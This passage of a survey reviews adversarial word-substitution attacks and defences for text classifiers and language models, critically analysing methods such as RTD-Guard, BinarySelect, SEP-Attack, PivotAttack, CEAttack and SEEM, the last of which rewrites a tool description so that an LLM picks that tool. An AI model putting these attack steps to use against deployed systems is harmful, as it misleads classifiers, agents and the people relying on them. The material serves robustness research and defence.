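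Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, take this approach with white-box access. Their detector ranks the words by gradient, hides each of the top 20 in turn and measures how far the text's embedding moves. For a text embedding e, and e_k when word k is hidden, the sensitivity is

s_k = 1 − cos(e, e_k).

A small recurrent network then takes the importance and sensitivity scores in the order of the text and predicts whether someone has altered the text. It is trained on labelled examples of attacks.

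Altered texts were about twice as sensitive as ordinary ones, averaging 0.028 compared with 0.014. Choosing the 20 words at random gave almost the same ratio, 1.88 instead of 1.93. Altered texts therefore seem to be less stable throughout, including at words the model does not rely on.

The ranking still helped detection. Across 18 combinations of dataset, attack and victim model, the detector was 88.5 percent accurate on average with gradient ranking and 77.5 percent with random selection. Choosing better words to hide explains only part of this difference, because the random version also gives every selected word an importance score of 1, so the network loses the information in the real scores.

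Tuck and Verma checked whether rankings that placed the altered words higher also gave better detection. The rank correlation between the two was 0.66 for BERT-Attack and 0.52 for TextFooler, but −0.10 for DeepWordBug, which is indistinguishable from zero. On IMDB reviews, selecting words at random was enough to detect DeepWordBug's misspellings with about 93 percent accuracy.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *RTD-Guard* that a defender should not rank words by importance. The attacker ranks words by their effect on the original label, but the defender sees only the label after the attack. If the attack has changed the label from "positive" to "negative", the defender's ranking will find the words that support "negative". In an ordinary text, the same ranking finds the words that carry the meaning, and hiding them also lowers the model's confidence, which can cause a false alarm.

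Their detector looks for words that seem out of place instead. It uses ELECTRA, a language model whose training resembles the attacker's replacement step. During that training, one network replaces some of the words in a text with plausible alternatives, and a second network learns to identify the replacements. RTD-Guard uses the second network without further training:

1. Estimate the probability that each token in the text is a replacement.
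2. Hide the five most suspicious tokens.
3. Query the victim model with the text before and after hiding them.
4. Square the change in the probability of the label the model first gave, and flag the text if the result exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3.

In one altered news item, "fraud squad chief" had become "hoax battalion leiter", and the detector found all three replacements. In another, hiding the suspicious words changed the prediction from "Science/Technology" (63 percent confidence) back to the correct "Sports" (98 percent).

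The next table compares RTD-Guard with GradMask, which hides words with large gradients, and WDR, which is trained on the effect of deleting each word. It shows the percentage of altered news items that each detector caught while wrongly flagging 10 percent of unaltered ones.

| Attack | RTD-Guard | GradMask | WDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 97.5 | 95.4 | 96.5 |
| PWWS | 98.1 | 90.9 | 94.2 |
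| BAE | 98.1 | 90.6 | 91.4 |
| TFAdjusted | 100.0 | 99.0 | 94.1 |

RTD-Guard caught the most in every case, but the importance-based detectors came close, so the paper's claim that the changed label "severely degrades" detection by importance is hard to accept. Tuck and Verma's results also count against it. On Yelp reviews with one to six altered words, their gradient ranking placed more than 80 percent of those words in the top 20, even though the defender saw only the changed label.

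The second part of the argument, about false alarms, has better support. When Zhu, Li and colleagues increased the number of hidden words, GradMask made more mistakes on ordinary texts, while RTD-Guard's performance stayed stable or improved. The words that look most out of place in an ordinary text tend to be names and rare terms, which often have little effect on the label.

RTD-Guard took 35 seconds to check 2,444 news items, compared with 168 for GradMask and 384 for WDR. Because it looks for unnatural replacements, it should work equally well whether or not an attack uses ranking to choose which words to replace. However, the experiments cover only attacks that rank words and try to fool the classifier but not the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could use ELECTRA to reject suspicious replacements, much as other attacks use a grammar checker.

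### Guarantees that hold in any order

A certified defence aims to prove that no allowed set of replacements can change the label. Let S(w) be the synonyms that the defender allows for word w. The guarantee covers every text X′ that keeps each word w_i or replaces it with a member of S(w_i), and requires

F(X′) = F(X) = Y for every such X′.

If the proof holds for a text, an attack limited to those synonyms must fail, whether it uses a ranking, a genetic algorithm or a random search. The defender can't test every combination of synonyms, so they have to calculate a limit on how much any combination could change the output.

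Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, propose a limit based on the model's first and second derivatives. Let δ_j be the change that the replacements make to entry j of the model's input. Let M_ij be an upper limit on how strongly output i can respond to that entry, and T_ijk a limit on how quickly this response can change as entry k changes. The change in output i is then at most

Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_j,k T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|.

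If the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest possible score, the prediction can't change. Bouri and colleagues penalise large values of M and T during training, which pushes the model towards smoother behaviour.

The second sum does not make the guarantee stronger. M already limits the first derivatives everywhere in the input region, so if that region includes the points between the two inputs, the first sum alone is a valid limit. Adding a term that can't be negative can only loosen it. The penalty on T may still make the model more robust, but that would need to be tested in experiments.

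The paper's headline result is 90.7 percent "certified robust accuracy" for a convolutional network that sorts questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics. This is the network's accuracy under a particle swarm attack, not the share of texts with a proven guarantee. It was measured only on texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. The defence lowered accuracy on unattacked texts from 72.6 to 63.3 percent, so if the sample is representative, the network would classify about 57 percent of all texts correctly under attack.

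This affects the comparison with an earlier defence, GBM, which limits only first derivatives and is listed at 67.3 percent accuracy under the same attack. Every earlier defence in the comparison is less accurate under attack than without it, but S-GBT on Yahoo Answers is more than 20 points more accurate under attack. The earlier defences' figures may therefore count all texts, including those the model misclassified before the attack. If they do, GBM did better than S-GBT on this test.

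Accuracy under a third defence, interval bound propagation, varied little between attacks, which is closer to what a guarantee should produce. The method calculates a range that contains the embedding of every possible synonym and tracks that range through the network layer by layer. On IMDB reviews, a convolutional network trained this way had an accuracy of 75.9 percent under PWWS, which ranks words, 76.0 percent under a genetic attack and 75.9 percent under a particle swarm attack. For S-GBT, the figures were 80.3, 83.0 and 92.3 percent.

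The choice of synonyms still limits such guarantees. Bouri and colleagues allow each word to be replaced by up to eight of its close neighbours in GloVe, but the attacks in their experiments took words from WordNet, counter-fitted embeddings and HowNet. A guarantee for the GloVe neighbours would not cover a replacement that appears only in one of the other sources, or an attack that inserts or deletes words.

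## 2020 to 2026: ranking with fewer queries, or from labels alone

Ranking words by deletion takes one query per word, or about 215 for an average IMDB review, and it needs probabilities that many online services don't return. Since 2020, researchers have looked for ways to find the important words with fewer queries or from labels alone.

### Word scores learned in advance

An attacker can learn which words matter from a different model. In *Explain2Attack*, Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020) trained two networks on texts similar to the ones under attack, such as Yelp reviews for an attack on a classifier of IMDB reviews. One network selects a few words from each text and the other predicts the label from those words alone, so the selector learns which words best predict the label. The attacker then ranks the words of a new text by the selector's scores, without querying the victim model.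 The rest of the attack follows TextFooler and still needs the victim's probabilities to compare synonyms.

Against BERT on IMDB reviews, this lowered the average number of queries from 981 to 874, with almost the same after-attack accuracy (11.3 percent, compared with TextFooler's 11.9). The attack avoided about 215 ranking queries per review, but its total fell by only 107. It probably used the rest to replace less important words, since the average number of changed words rose from 18.7 to 22. On short film reviews, it saved no queries against BERT. Hossam and colleagues also report results only for the training dataset that worked best against each victim model, which a real attacker could not know in advance.

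Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, made the PWWS ranking cheaper. Instead of querying the victim with every synonym of every word, as PWWS does, their attack groups synonyms that lead to similar sentences and queries only one from each group. To form the groups, a sentence encoder turns each rewritten text into a vector, and the attack checks on which side of d random planes the vector lies. Texts that fall on the same side of every plane share a group. For two vectors at an angle θ, the probability of this is

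(1 − θ/π)^d.

The paper sets d = 5, which gives at most 32 groups and puts two vectors 10 degrees apart in the same group about 75 percent of the time. The attack takes the largest drop in probability that any group causes and multiplies it by an attention weight, which measures how much a network trained on another dataset relies on the word.

Against BERT on IMDB reviews, the attack needed 563 queries, compared with 1,584 for PWWS. It succeeded slightly less often (96.4 percent versus 97.5) and changed more of the words (7.5 percent versus 5.2). The table shows the results when Maheshwary and colleagues removed parts of the ranking.

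| Ranking | Success rate (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 90.5 | 13.3 | 508 |
| Attention only | 94.0 | 9.3 | 851 |
| Grouped synonyms only | 95.3 | 8.0 | 695 |
| Both | 96.4 | 7.5 | 563 |

The full ranking had a success rate 6 points higher than a random order, changed nearly half as many words, and used only 55 more queries. The 851 queries for attention alone are hard to explain, because that version should need no queries for ranking and it changed fewer words than the random order did.

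CRank, another method from 2021, scores each word once and reuses the score in every text that contains it. To score a word, it masks the surrounding words and queries the victim model. In tests on two small networks, the average number of queries fell from 102 to 25, and the success rate fell by 1 point. But a reused score can't reflect context, so "dull" gets the same score in "never dull" as in "rather dull".

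### BinarySelect

Ghosh and Rusert's BinarySelect still uses the victim's own probabilities but doesn't test words one at a time. It splits the text in half and queries the victim twice, each time with one half removed. It then splits the half whose removal lowers the probability more, and repeats the process until it reaches a single word.

In this example, which uses invented probabilities, a classifier gives a 0.95 probability of "positive" to the 16-word review "We saw this film one rainy Sunday and the acting was superb from start to finish". The table shows the probability of "positive" after each removal, always starting from the full review.

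| Split | First part removed | Probability | Second part removed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | We saw this film one rainy Sunday and | 0.94 | the acting was superb from start to finish | 0.55 |
| 2 | the acting was superb | 0.58 | from start to finish | 0.93 |
| 3 | the acting | 0.92 | was superb | 0.60 |
| 4 | was | 0.94 | superb | 0.62 |

BinarySelect has found "superb" in 8 queries, while deleting every word in turn takes 16. In general, a text of n words needs log₂(n) splits, and each split costs two queries, so finding one word takes about

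2 × log₂(n)

queries. That is 16 queries for a text of 256 words. (The pseudocode in the paper queries each half on its own instead of the text without it, and then continues in the half with the lower score. This would lead the search away from "superb", so it is probably a slip.)

If replacing "superb" does not change the label, the attack needs another word. BinarySelect stores every result in a tree and resumes at the untested segment whose removal lowered the probability most. Here that is "the acting", and splitting it takes two more queries. A second search takes fewer queries than the first, but it usually still needs some. If the next word is instead in the first half of the review, which the search has not yet split, finding it takes six more queries. A third word could then take another four, bringing the total to 18, which is more than the 16 that deletion needs to rank every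 word. Scoring all 16 words with BinarySelect takes 30 queries, because the method also queries the larger segments. For a review of n words, where n is a power of 2, scoring every word takes 2n − 2 queries.

BinarySelect saves more queries on longer texts. When Ghosh and Rusert searched for ten words in each of 1,000 IMDB reviews, BinarySelect needed an average of 57 queries, compared with 231 for deletion. On short news items, it needed 36, compared with 40.

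BinarySelect does not always find the words that deletion would rank highest. The top word by deletion was among its first ten in 745 of 1,000 news items, but in only 417 of the IMDB reviews. Splitting can miss a word when a neighbour cancels its effect. In "The acting was never dull", with the invented probabilities from earlier, making "never" unknown lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.15. Removing "never dull" lowers it only to 0.53, so the segment looks less important than the word inside it.

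### When many words must change

Ghosh and Rusert built BinarySelect into an attack that replaces words with WordNet synonyms, and compared it with the same attack using deletion instead. They also varied the number of words the attack could change. The table gives results for DistilBERT on IMDB reviews, where the model was 96.8 percent accurate before the attack. The query counts include failed attacks.

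| Most words changed | Deletion: accuracy (%) | Queries | BinarySelect: accuracy (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.7 | 266 | 80.8 | 78 |
| 15 | 37.2 | 305 | 58.2 | 156 |
| 30 | 20.9 | 337 | 39.5 | 231 |
| 50 | 12.0 | 359 | 27.2 | 294 |
| No limit | 3.4 | 407 | 3.8 | 526 |

With a limit of five words, BinarySelect made less than a third as many queries, but it fooled the model about half as often. With no limit, the two attacks were almost equally strong, but BinarySelect needed 119 more queries. It had to query most of the tree, and its less accurate choices probably led it to try more synonyms.

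Comparing attacks of similar strength gives a fairer view of the query savings. BinarySelect, allowed to change up to 30 words, left the model at 39.5 percent accuracy after 231 queries. Deletion, allowed to change up to 15, left it at 37.2 percent after 305. BinarySelect used about a quarter fewer queries for nearly the same effect, but its higher word limit makes it harder to keep the text's meaning.

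The best choice would be BinarySelect for texts that need few changes and deletion for the rest. In a simulation that assumed the attacker already knew how many changes each text needed, this combination lowered the model's accuracy to 3.4 percent, the same as deletion alone, with 341 queries instead of 407. Because a real attacker has to guess the number of changes, Ghosh and Rusert tried guessing from the model's confidence in the original label, which was slightly higher for texts that needed more changes. This took at least 419 queries, more than deletion alone.

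### Hybrids of splitting and deletion

Belde and colleagues combined the two methods within each text. Their hybrid splits the text until a segment is shorter than a threshold of 10 percent of the original length, then deletes the remaining words one by one. For a 200-word review, it switches to deletion at about 20 words.

They also allowed splits into N parts instead of two. Finding a word in a text of n words then takes about N × log_N(n) queries, which equals ln(n) × N / ln(N). Among whole numbers, N / ln(N) is smallest at 3, where it is 2.73, compared with 2.89 at 2 and 3.35 at 6. This matches the experiments on IMDB reviews with DistilBERT, where splitting without switching to deletion took 461 queries with three parts, 484 with two and 569 with six.

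A sentence-level version makes the first split at sentence boundaries. For a review of ten sentences with 20 words each, it removes each sentence in turn, then each word of the most important sentence, for a total of 30 queries. TextBugger had also ranked sentences before words, but it sent each sentence to the victim model on its own.

The table compares this version (N = 3) with the two older methods on IMDB reviews. The attacks could change any number of words, and the counts cover successful attacks only. Success rates are in brackets.

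| Victim model | Deletion | BinarySelect | Sentence-level hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 425 (99%) | 484 (98%) | 362 (98%) |
| DeBERTa | 303 (70%) | 372 (71%) | 302 (71%) |
| GPT-2 | 593 (90%) | 652 (90%) | 443 (98%) |
| GPT-Neo | 462 (98%) | 583 (98%) | 445 (98%) |
| T5 | 412 (99%) | 480 (98%) | 368 (98%) |
| Llama 3 | 430 (98%) | 547 (98%) | 454 (97%) |

BinarySelect needed more queries than deletion against every model, which confirms that its savings disappear when an attack may change any number of words. Belde and colleagues illustrate their hybrid's headline saving of about 26 percent with the fall from BinarySelect's 484 queries to 362 on DistilBERT. Deletion needed only 425 queries on that model, so the hybrid's saving over deletion is 15 percent. Averaged over the six models, the hybrid needed about 24 percent fewer queries than BinarySelect but only 10 percent fewer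 than deletion.

Some of that 10 percent also comes from lowering text quality, since the hybrid changed 9 percent of the words in the DistilBERT attack and deletion changed 7 percent. On the shorter Yelp reviews, the hybrid needed about as many queries as deletion against DistilBERT (319 versus 329) and more than deletion against GPT-2 and T5.

### Ranking words on surrogate models

An attacker can avoid nearly all queries to the victim by ranking the words on surrogates, which are models for the same task that the attacker controls. *SEP-Attack* uses four. To attack BERT, for example, it uses two related models, ALBERT and RoBERTa, and two older networks. Let M_n,Y(X) be the probability that surrogate n gives to the correct label Y, and let w_n be the weight of that surrogate. The surrogates' combined margin is

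m(X) = Σ_n w_n × [M_n,Y(X) − max M_n,Z(X)],

where the maximum is over all wrong labels Z. A word ranks high if deleting it leaves a low margin. The attack then does the following:

1. Draw an order at random, with important words more likely to come early.
2. Replace words in that order, choosing the synonym that lowers the margin most, until 20 percent of the text has changed.
3. Put original words back, starting with those whose return raises the margin least, until no more than 15 percent of the text differs.

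The deliberate overshoot in step 2 makes up for ranking errors, because step 3 can undo replacements that mattered little. The attack runs the three steps ten times for each of four sets of weights, which it selects to be as different from one another as possible, producing 40 candidate texts. It sends ten of them to the victim and succeeds if any changes the label.

To choose the ten, the attack swaps a few words in each candidate for close synonyms and prefers candidates whose margin stays low. A text that fools the surrogates only with one exact combination of words is less likely to fool a different model.

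The table gives success rates against BERT. TextFooler had soft labels and HQA-Attack had only hard labels, with 100 queries each.

| Texts | TextFooler, 100 queries (%) | HQA-Attack, 100 queries (%) | SEP-Attack, 10 queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 47.1 | 61.4 | 70.2 |
| News items | 18.8 | 33.0 | 58.8 |
| Yelp reviews | 14.8 | 34.4 | 93.0 |
| IMDB reviews | 7.1 | 27.8 | 99.1 |

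TextFooler does badly on long reviews because it often uses up its 100 queries before it has scored every word. HQA-Attack gets less information from each query but uses none on deleting words one by one, and it was ahead on all four datasets.

Besides its ten queries to the victim, SEP-Attack calls its surrogate models many times. It also needs surrogates that already perform the victim's task well, which may be realistic for common tasks such as judging sentiment. On 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack fooled Google's cloud service 75.3 percent of the time, while HQA-Attack succeeded 37.1 percent of the time with ten times as many queries.

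The more elaborate parts of the method seem to add little. On news items, the full attack had a success rate of 58.8 percent, compared with 57.3 percent with randomly drawn weights and 58.4 percent without the final selection of candidates. On Yelp, the selection probably adds 0.3 points, since the success rate was 92.7 percent without it and the main result for the full attack is 93.0. The paper's comparison gives 99.1 percent for the full attack on Yelp, but that is the main result for IMDB.

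### Starting from a text that already fools the model

SEP-Attack doesn't need the victim's probabilities, but an attacker without good surrogates has to learn from the victim's labels. Deleting one word from the original text usually leaves the label unchanged. But if the text is already close to the decision boundary, changing a single word can flip the label.

The attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) starts from a heavily altered text and has three stages.

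1. Replace words at random positions with random synonyms until the label changes, up to 30 percent of the text. The attack finds synonyms in counter-fitted embeddings, as TextFooler does.
2. Put each original word back on its own and note which ones leave the label wrong. Sort these by how similar the restored text is to the original, and restore them in that order for as long as the label stays wrong.
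3. Improve the remaining replacements with a genetic algorithm.

Suppose stage 1 turns the example into "We saw this movie one wet Sunday and the performance was lavish from start to finish", and the model labels it negative. Restoring "film", "rainy" or "acting" leaves the label negative, while restoring "superb" turns it positive again, so the attacker can identify the word that matters from labels alone. Stage 2 also ranks words, but by how much closer restoring each one brings the text to the original meaning, not by its effect on the victim. The attacker can compute this similarity without any probabilities from the victim.

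Every text in the genetic algorithm's population already has a wrong label, and the fittest text is the one most similar to the original. A mutation tries to restore an original word or find a closer synonym, and the attack discards any result that brings back the correct label. The soft-label genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues instead tries to raise the probability of a wrong label.

The attack cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews to 1.1 percent by changing 3.1 percent of the words, while TextFooler cut it to 13.6 percent by changing 6.1 percent. It was also stronger on short film reviews, where it left BERT with 7.4 percent accuracy compared with TextFooler's 11.5, but slightly weaker on the entailment dataset SNLI. It can do better with less information because it maximises similarity without requiring a minimum, and because its genetic algorithm can revise earlier choices for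 up to 100 generations. In a check of a quarter of the examples, a person gave 96 percent of the altered IMDB reviews their original label.

On IMDB reviews, the random start changed 20.1 percent of the words. Of the two later stages, restoration alone reduced this to 6.0 percent and the genetic algorithm alone to 4.2 percent. Together they reduced it to 3.1 percent. The genetic algorithm took at least five times as long without restoration.

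The paper reports success rates but no query counts, and the method can require many queries. For a 200-word review, stage 1 can change 60 words and query the model after each change. Stage 2 can then use 60 queries to test the words separately and almost as many to restore them in order. The two stages can therefore take up to about 180 queries, and the genetic algorithm that follows can add thousands more over 100 generations of about 30 texts.

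Later attacks kept the altered starting point and tried to use queries more efficiently. According to Liang and colleagues, TextHacker (2022) keeps a table of word importance, updates it based on which edits changed the label, and uses it to guide the search for a text with fewer changes. This brings back word ranking, but the attack builds the ranking as it runs instead of beforehand.

HQA-Attack (2023) concentrates on restoring original words and improving the replacements that remain. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) describes it as refining the substitutions at critical positions while keeping the label wrong. According to *SEP-Attack*, HQA-Attack also looks for a "transition word" and estimates a direction in the space of word vectors. The transition word is an intermediate synonym that lets the attack test a promising direction without trying every synonym.

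### Estimating importance from labels

LimeAttack (2023) starts from the original text and builds a ranking from labels before replacing anything. It adapts LIME, a method for explaining a model's predictions. The attacker sends the victim many copies of the text with different words hidden, and fits a simple linear model to the labels that come back. Let z_i be 1 if a copy keeps word i and 0 if it hides it, and let y be 1 if the label stays the same. The linear model is

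y ≈ b + Σ_i w_i × z_i,

where b is a constant and w_i estimates how much word i supports the current label. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The attack ranks the words by these weights and then uses beam search to find replacements.

Hiding several words at once makes the labels informative. Suppose the attacker sends 40 copies of the 16-word review, each with about half the words hidden. Of the 20 copies that keep "superb", 18 stay positive, compared with only 8 of the 20 that hide it. The weight of "superb" is then about 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If 13 of the 20 copies that keep "Sunday" stay positive, and so do 13 of the 20 that hide it, its weight is about 0. These estimates are noisy when the attacker makes few queries, and for long texts the linear model can have more weights than there are copies to fit them with.

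A linear model also scores each word separately. Liang and colleagues found that LimeAttack chose "even" and "it" instead of "hard" and "resist" in the earlier example, "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm even if ..."

### PivotAttack

Liang and colleagues' own attack, PivotAttack, from March 2026, looks for groups of words instead. A pivot set S is a small group of words that keeps the label in place even when other words change. Its strength is the retention precision

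p_S = the probability that F(z) = F(X),

where z is a copy of the text that keeps all the words in S and hides others at random. The attack wants the smallest set with a precision of at least 0.85. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" was not enough, but keeping "great" and "character" was.

The attack builds the set one word at a time. At each step, it must find the best remaining word without testing every candidate equally, which is a multi-armed bandit problem. The attack keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each candidate set's precision, and uses its next queries where they best separate the leading set from its closest rival. Once the attack has a pivot set, it replaces its words with neighbours from counter-fitted embeddings.

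Replacing every word in a pivot set does not always change the label. If a review contains both "brilliant" and "superb", keeping either may be enough to preserve the label, so replacing only one may not change it. This may be why PivotAttack needs a fallback. If it has replaced all the pivot words and still has queries left, it ranks the other words by the precision estimates it has already made and attacks them in that order.

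With a budget of 100 queries, the attack uses up to 80 to find the pivot set. The Yelp reviews in the test average 133 words, so this is less than one query per word. The theory behind the bandit method guarantees a set whose precision is within ε of the best available with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper sets ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.85, so the precision is only guaranteed to be within 0.9 of the best at least 15 percent of the time. Precision always lies between 0 and 1, so this guarantees almost nothing, and the evidence for the method is its test results.

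The table gives success rates against BERT with 100 queries per text. HyGloadAttack (2024) starts from a heavily altered text and combines several ways of improving it. SST-2 is another set of film-review sentences.

| Texts | PivotAttack (%) | LimeAttack (%) | TextHacker (%) | HyGloadAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 9.7 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 9.7 |
| Yahoo questions | 39.7 | 36.6 | 34.6 | 36.0 |
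| Short film reviews | 47.5 | 40.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
| Amazon reviews | 15.5 | 13.4 | 14.8 | 16.3 |
| SST-2 | 30.6 | 27.2 | 19.2 | 25.0 |

PivotAttack was clearly ahead on the short texts. On the longer reviews, it tied with HyGloadAttack on Yelp and came second on Amazon, but it changed fewer words (1.0 percent against 2.1 percent on Yelp).

Liang and colleagues also tested how much the choice of words contributes by replacing the pivot set with random words and attacking a recurrent network with the same budget of 100 queries. The success rate fell from 16.8 to 13.7 percent on Yelp and from 50.6 to 46.0 percent on short film reviews. The search for pivot words therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the successes on Yelp and less than a tenth on the film reviews. Putting the remaining words in random order, instead of ranking them, lowered the success rate by only 0.2 and 0.4 percentage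 points. The full attack relaxes its limit on changed words when many queries are left. Fixing that limit at 10 percent lowered the success rate by 2.4 and 3.4 points, almost as much as replacing the pivot set.

### Chains of attacks

Attacks that search in different ways often succeed on different texts. OASIS (Chen et al., August 2026) runs three existing hard-label attacks one after another, with a shared budget of 1,000 queries. If one fails, the next starts again from the original text. A result counts only if it changes at most 10 percent of the words and has a similarity of at least 0.9.

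A genetic algorithm chose the three attacks and their order, searching for chains with high success rates and few changed words. The winning chain was HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. The search was run once, on BERT and 100 short film reviews, and the same chain was then used against other models and datasets. VIWHard (2025) trains a separate model to recognise important words without querying the victim, much as Explain2Attack does. Two of the three attacks therefore estimate word importance, VIWHard with a model trained in advance and TextHacker from label changes.

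Testing every possible chain might have taken fewer evaluations than the genetic algorithm, although Chen and colleagues call it impractical. Seven attacks make only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ordered chains of three if none is repeated. The genetic algorithm had a population of 30 and ran for 10 generations, which allows for about 330 evaluations, but the actual number depends on how many repeated chains it skipped.

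The next table gives success rates against DistilBERT, with 1,000 queries for each method.

| Texts | OASIS (%) | HQA-Attack (%) | VIWHard (%) | LimeAttack (%) | TextHacker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 44.8 | 43.8 | 25.8 | 31.6 | 15.1 |
| News items | 36.8 | 32.5 | 12.2 | 12.9 | 9.8 |
| Yahoo questions | 61.2 | 55.6 | 27.7 | 30.6 | 21.8 |
| Yelp reviews | 75.1 | 73.9 | 12.5 | 19.0 | 19.0 |

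HQA-Attack accounted for most of the chain's success, and the other two attacks added 1 to 6 points. HQA-Attack also did far better than LimeAttack on every dataset. With 1,000 queries, starting from an altered text and restoring words seems to work better than ranking the original words by labels. Liang and colleagues did not test HQA-Attack, so the two papers don't show whether PivotAttack would beat it with 100 queries.

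Success rates from the two papers are not comparable, even for the same attack. On Yahoo questions with DistilBERT, Liang and colleagues measured 35.4 percent for TextHacker with 100 queries, while Chen and colleagues measured 21.8 percent with 1,000. Chen and colleagues set stricter limits on similarity and changed words, which probably lowered the success rate more than the extra queries raised it.

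The order of a chain can matter because an early attack may use up the queries. Against a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen 2.5 on Yahoo questions, OASIS succeeded 56.5 percent of the time. HQA-Attack alone succeeded 55.8 percent of the time, but a chain that ran VIWHard before it succeeded only 27.3 percent of the time. A third chain began with HQA-Attack and had the same budget, so it should have succeeded at least as often as HQA-Attack alone, but it succeeded only 49.5 percent of the time. Differences between runs or in how the researchers applied the limits could account for this. Either explanation would make OASIS's 0.7-point gain over HQA-Attack in this test too small to count as an improvement.

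## 2023 to 2026: language models as targets and as rewriters

A large language model returns text instead of label probabilities, so an attacker must first define F. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) pairs the input text X with a fixed prompt P that describes the task, and treats the model's answer, F(X; P), as the label. If X is a film review, P might ask whether it is positive or negative, and the attacker changes only the review.

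A ranking also needs a score. If the attacker can see the model's raw scores for the possible label words, a softmax turns them into probabilities, and soft-label attacks can run as they do on BERT. This is how Belde and colleagues could test their hybrids on Llama 3.

If a service returns only text, the attacker can estimate the probability of label Y by asking the same question m times and taking the share of answers that give Y. This works only if the model's answers vary from one call to the next. The estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the true probability. In "Perfect performance by the actor", deleting "perfect" lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.70. With 20 samples, the attacker would expect the count of positive answers to fall from about 20 to 14. Deleting "performance" lowered the probability only to 0.93, or from about 20 answers to 19,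 a change no larger than the noise. The method also requires many calls. Ranking the words of a 20-word text takes 420 calls, with 20 samples for each deletion and 20 for the original text.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, got a score with only two calls to the model. They first asked it for 20 guesses at the label, then asked it to rate its confidence in each guess from "Lowest" to "Highest", worth 1 to 5 points. A label's score is roughly its share of the points. Suppose 15 guesses are "positive" with 4 points each and five are "negative" with 2 points each. The score for "positive" is then 60/70, or 0.86. If a synonym changes this to 12 positive and eight negative guesses with 3 points each, the score falls to 0.60. The predicted label is still "positive", but the attacker can tell from the lower score that the synonym helped.

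Their attack, CEAttack, uses this score only to choose replacements. It randomly selects up to five words, tries synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings, and keeps a replacement if it lowers the score. The new text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original. The table compares its success rates with those of two earlier hard-label attacks, which start from a heavily altered text. The yes/no questions come from StrategyQA, a test of reasoning.

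| Model and texts | CEAttack (%) | SSPAttack (%) | TextHoaxer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SST-2 | 19.7 | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, news items | 30.7 | 26.7 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, yes/no questions | 45.7 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| Mistral 7B, SST-2 | 17.9 | 14.1 | 16.1 |
| Mistral 7B, news items | 38.3 | 20.0 | 26.4 |
| Mistral 7B, yes/no questions | 39.3 | 31.0 | 26.2 |

CEAttack's successful attacks took 11 to 43 queries on average, compared with 20 to 159 for SSPAttack. This advantage disappears when the averages include failed attacks. On SST-2 with Llama 3, CEAttack averaged 22 queries per text when failures were included, and SSPAttack averaged 11.

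The results don't support Formento and colleagues' expectation that the attack works better on models with more reliable confidence estimates. On SST-2, Llama 3's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). On the yes/no questions, the figure was only 0.66, yet the attack succeeded more than twice as often. Llama 3 answered only 60 percent of those questions correctly before the attack, so many of its correct answers may have been easy to overturn.

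The similarity check also let through some poor rewrites. One successful attack changed "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women".

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adapts TextFooler and TextBugger to use the model's stated confidence in place of its probabilities. The adapted attacks aim to lower that confidence, and they can change the system prompt or the worked examples instead of the user's question.

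### Success without a fixed set of labels

Some models score texts instead of labelling them. A search engine's ranking model scores documents for a query, and a reward model scores answers during another language model's training. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) count an attack on a ranking model as successful if an altered irrelevant document comes first, and an attack on a reward model as successful if an altered answer that people rejected outscores the one they preferred.

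They argue that success is harder to define for free-form answers, because a model can go wrong in an unlimited number of ways. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, use a second language model as a judge. In their tests, a model G answers a question q from a passage c, and the attacker may rewrite only the question, as q′. The attack succeeds if

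J(G(q, c)) = 1, J(G(q′, c)) = 0, and q and q′ each imply the other.

J is 1 if the judge finds the answer faithful to the passage and 0 otherwise. The first condition excludes questions that the model already got wrong, as attacks on classifiers skip misclassified texts. The last condition replaces a minimum similarity score with a test of meaning in both directions.

### Getting a model to pick a tool

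Many language models can call outside tools, such as a weather service, and choose between them by reading their descriptions. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *SEEM*, rewrite one tool's description so that the model picks it more often. Let p_t(d) be the probability that the model picks tool t when its description is d. The importance of a word w is

I(w) = p_t(d) − p_t(d without w).

The attack starts with the words whose I(w) has the largest absolute value, because words that lower the tool's chances are also worth changing.

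When the attacker can see only the model's choice, the attack ranks each word by how often deleting it changes that choice. Suppose deleting "live" from a weather tool's description changes which tool the model picks in six of 20 requests, while deleting "simple" changes it in only one. "Live" then ranks higher, although a single request would probably have shown no difference between the two words.

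SEEM then rewrites the description in two stages. It first tries deleting words, swapping neighbouring words, replacing words with synonyms and inserting similar words, and keeps the change that raises p_t most. It then ranks the words again and uses a beam search to edit their letters. The table shows how often each model picked the tool on a set of science questions.

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
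|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 5.2 | 99.3 |
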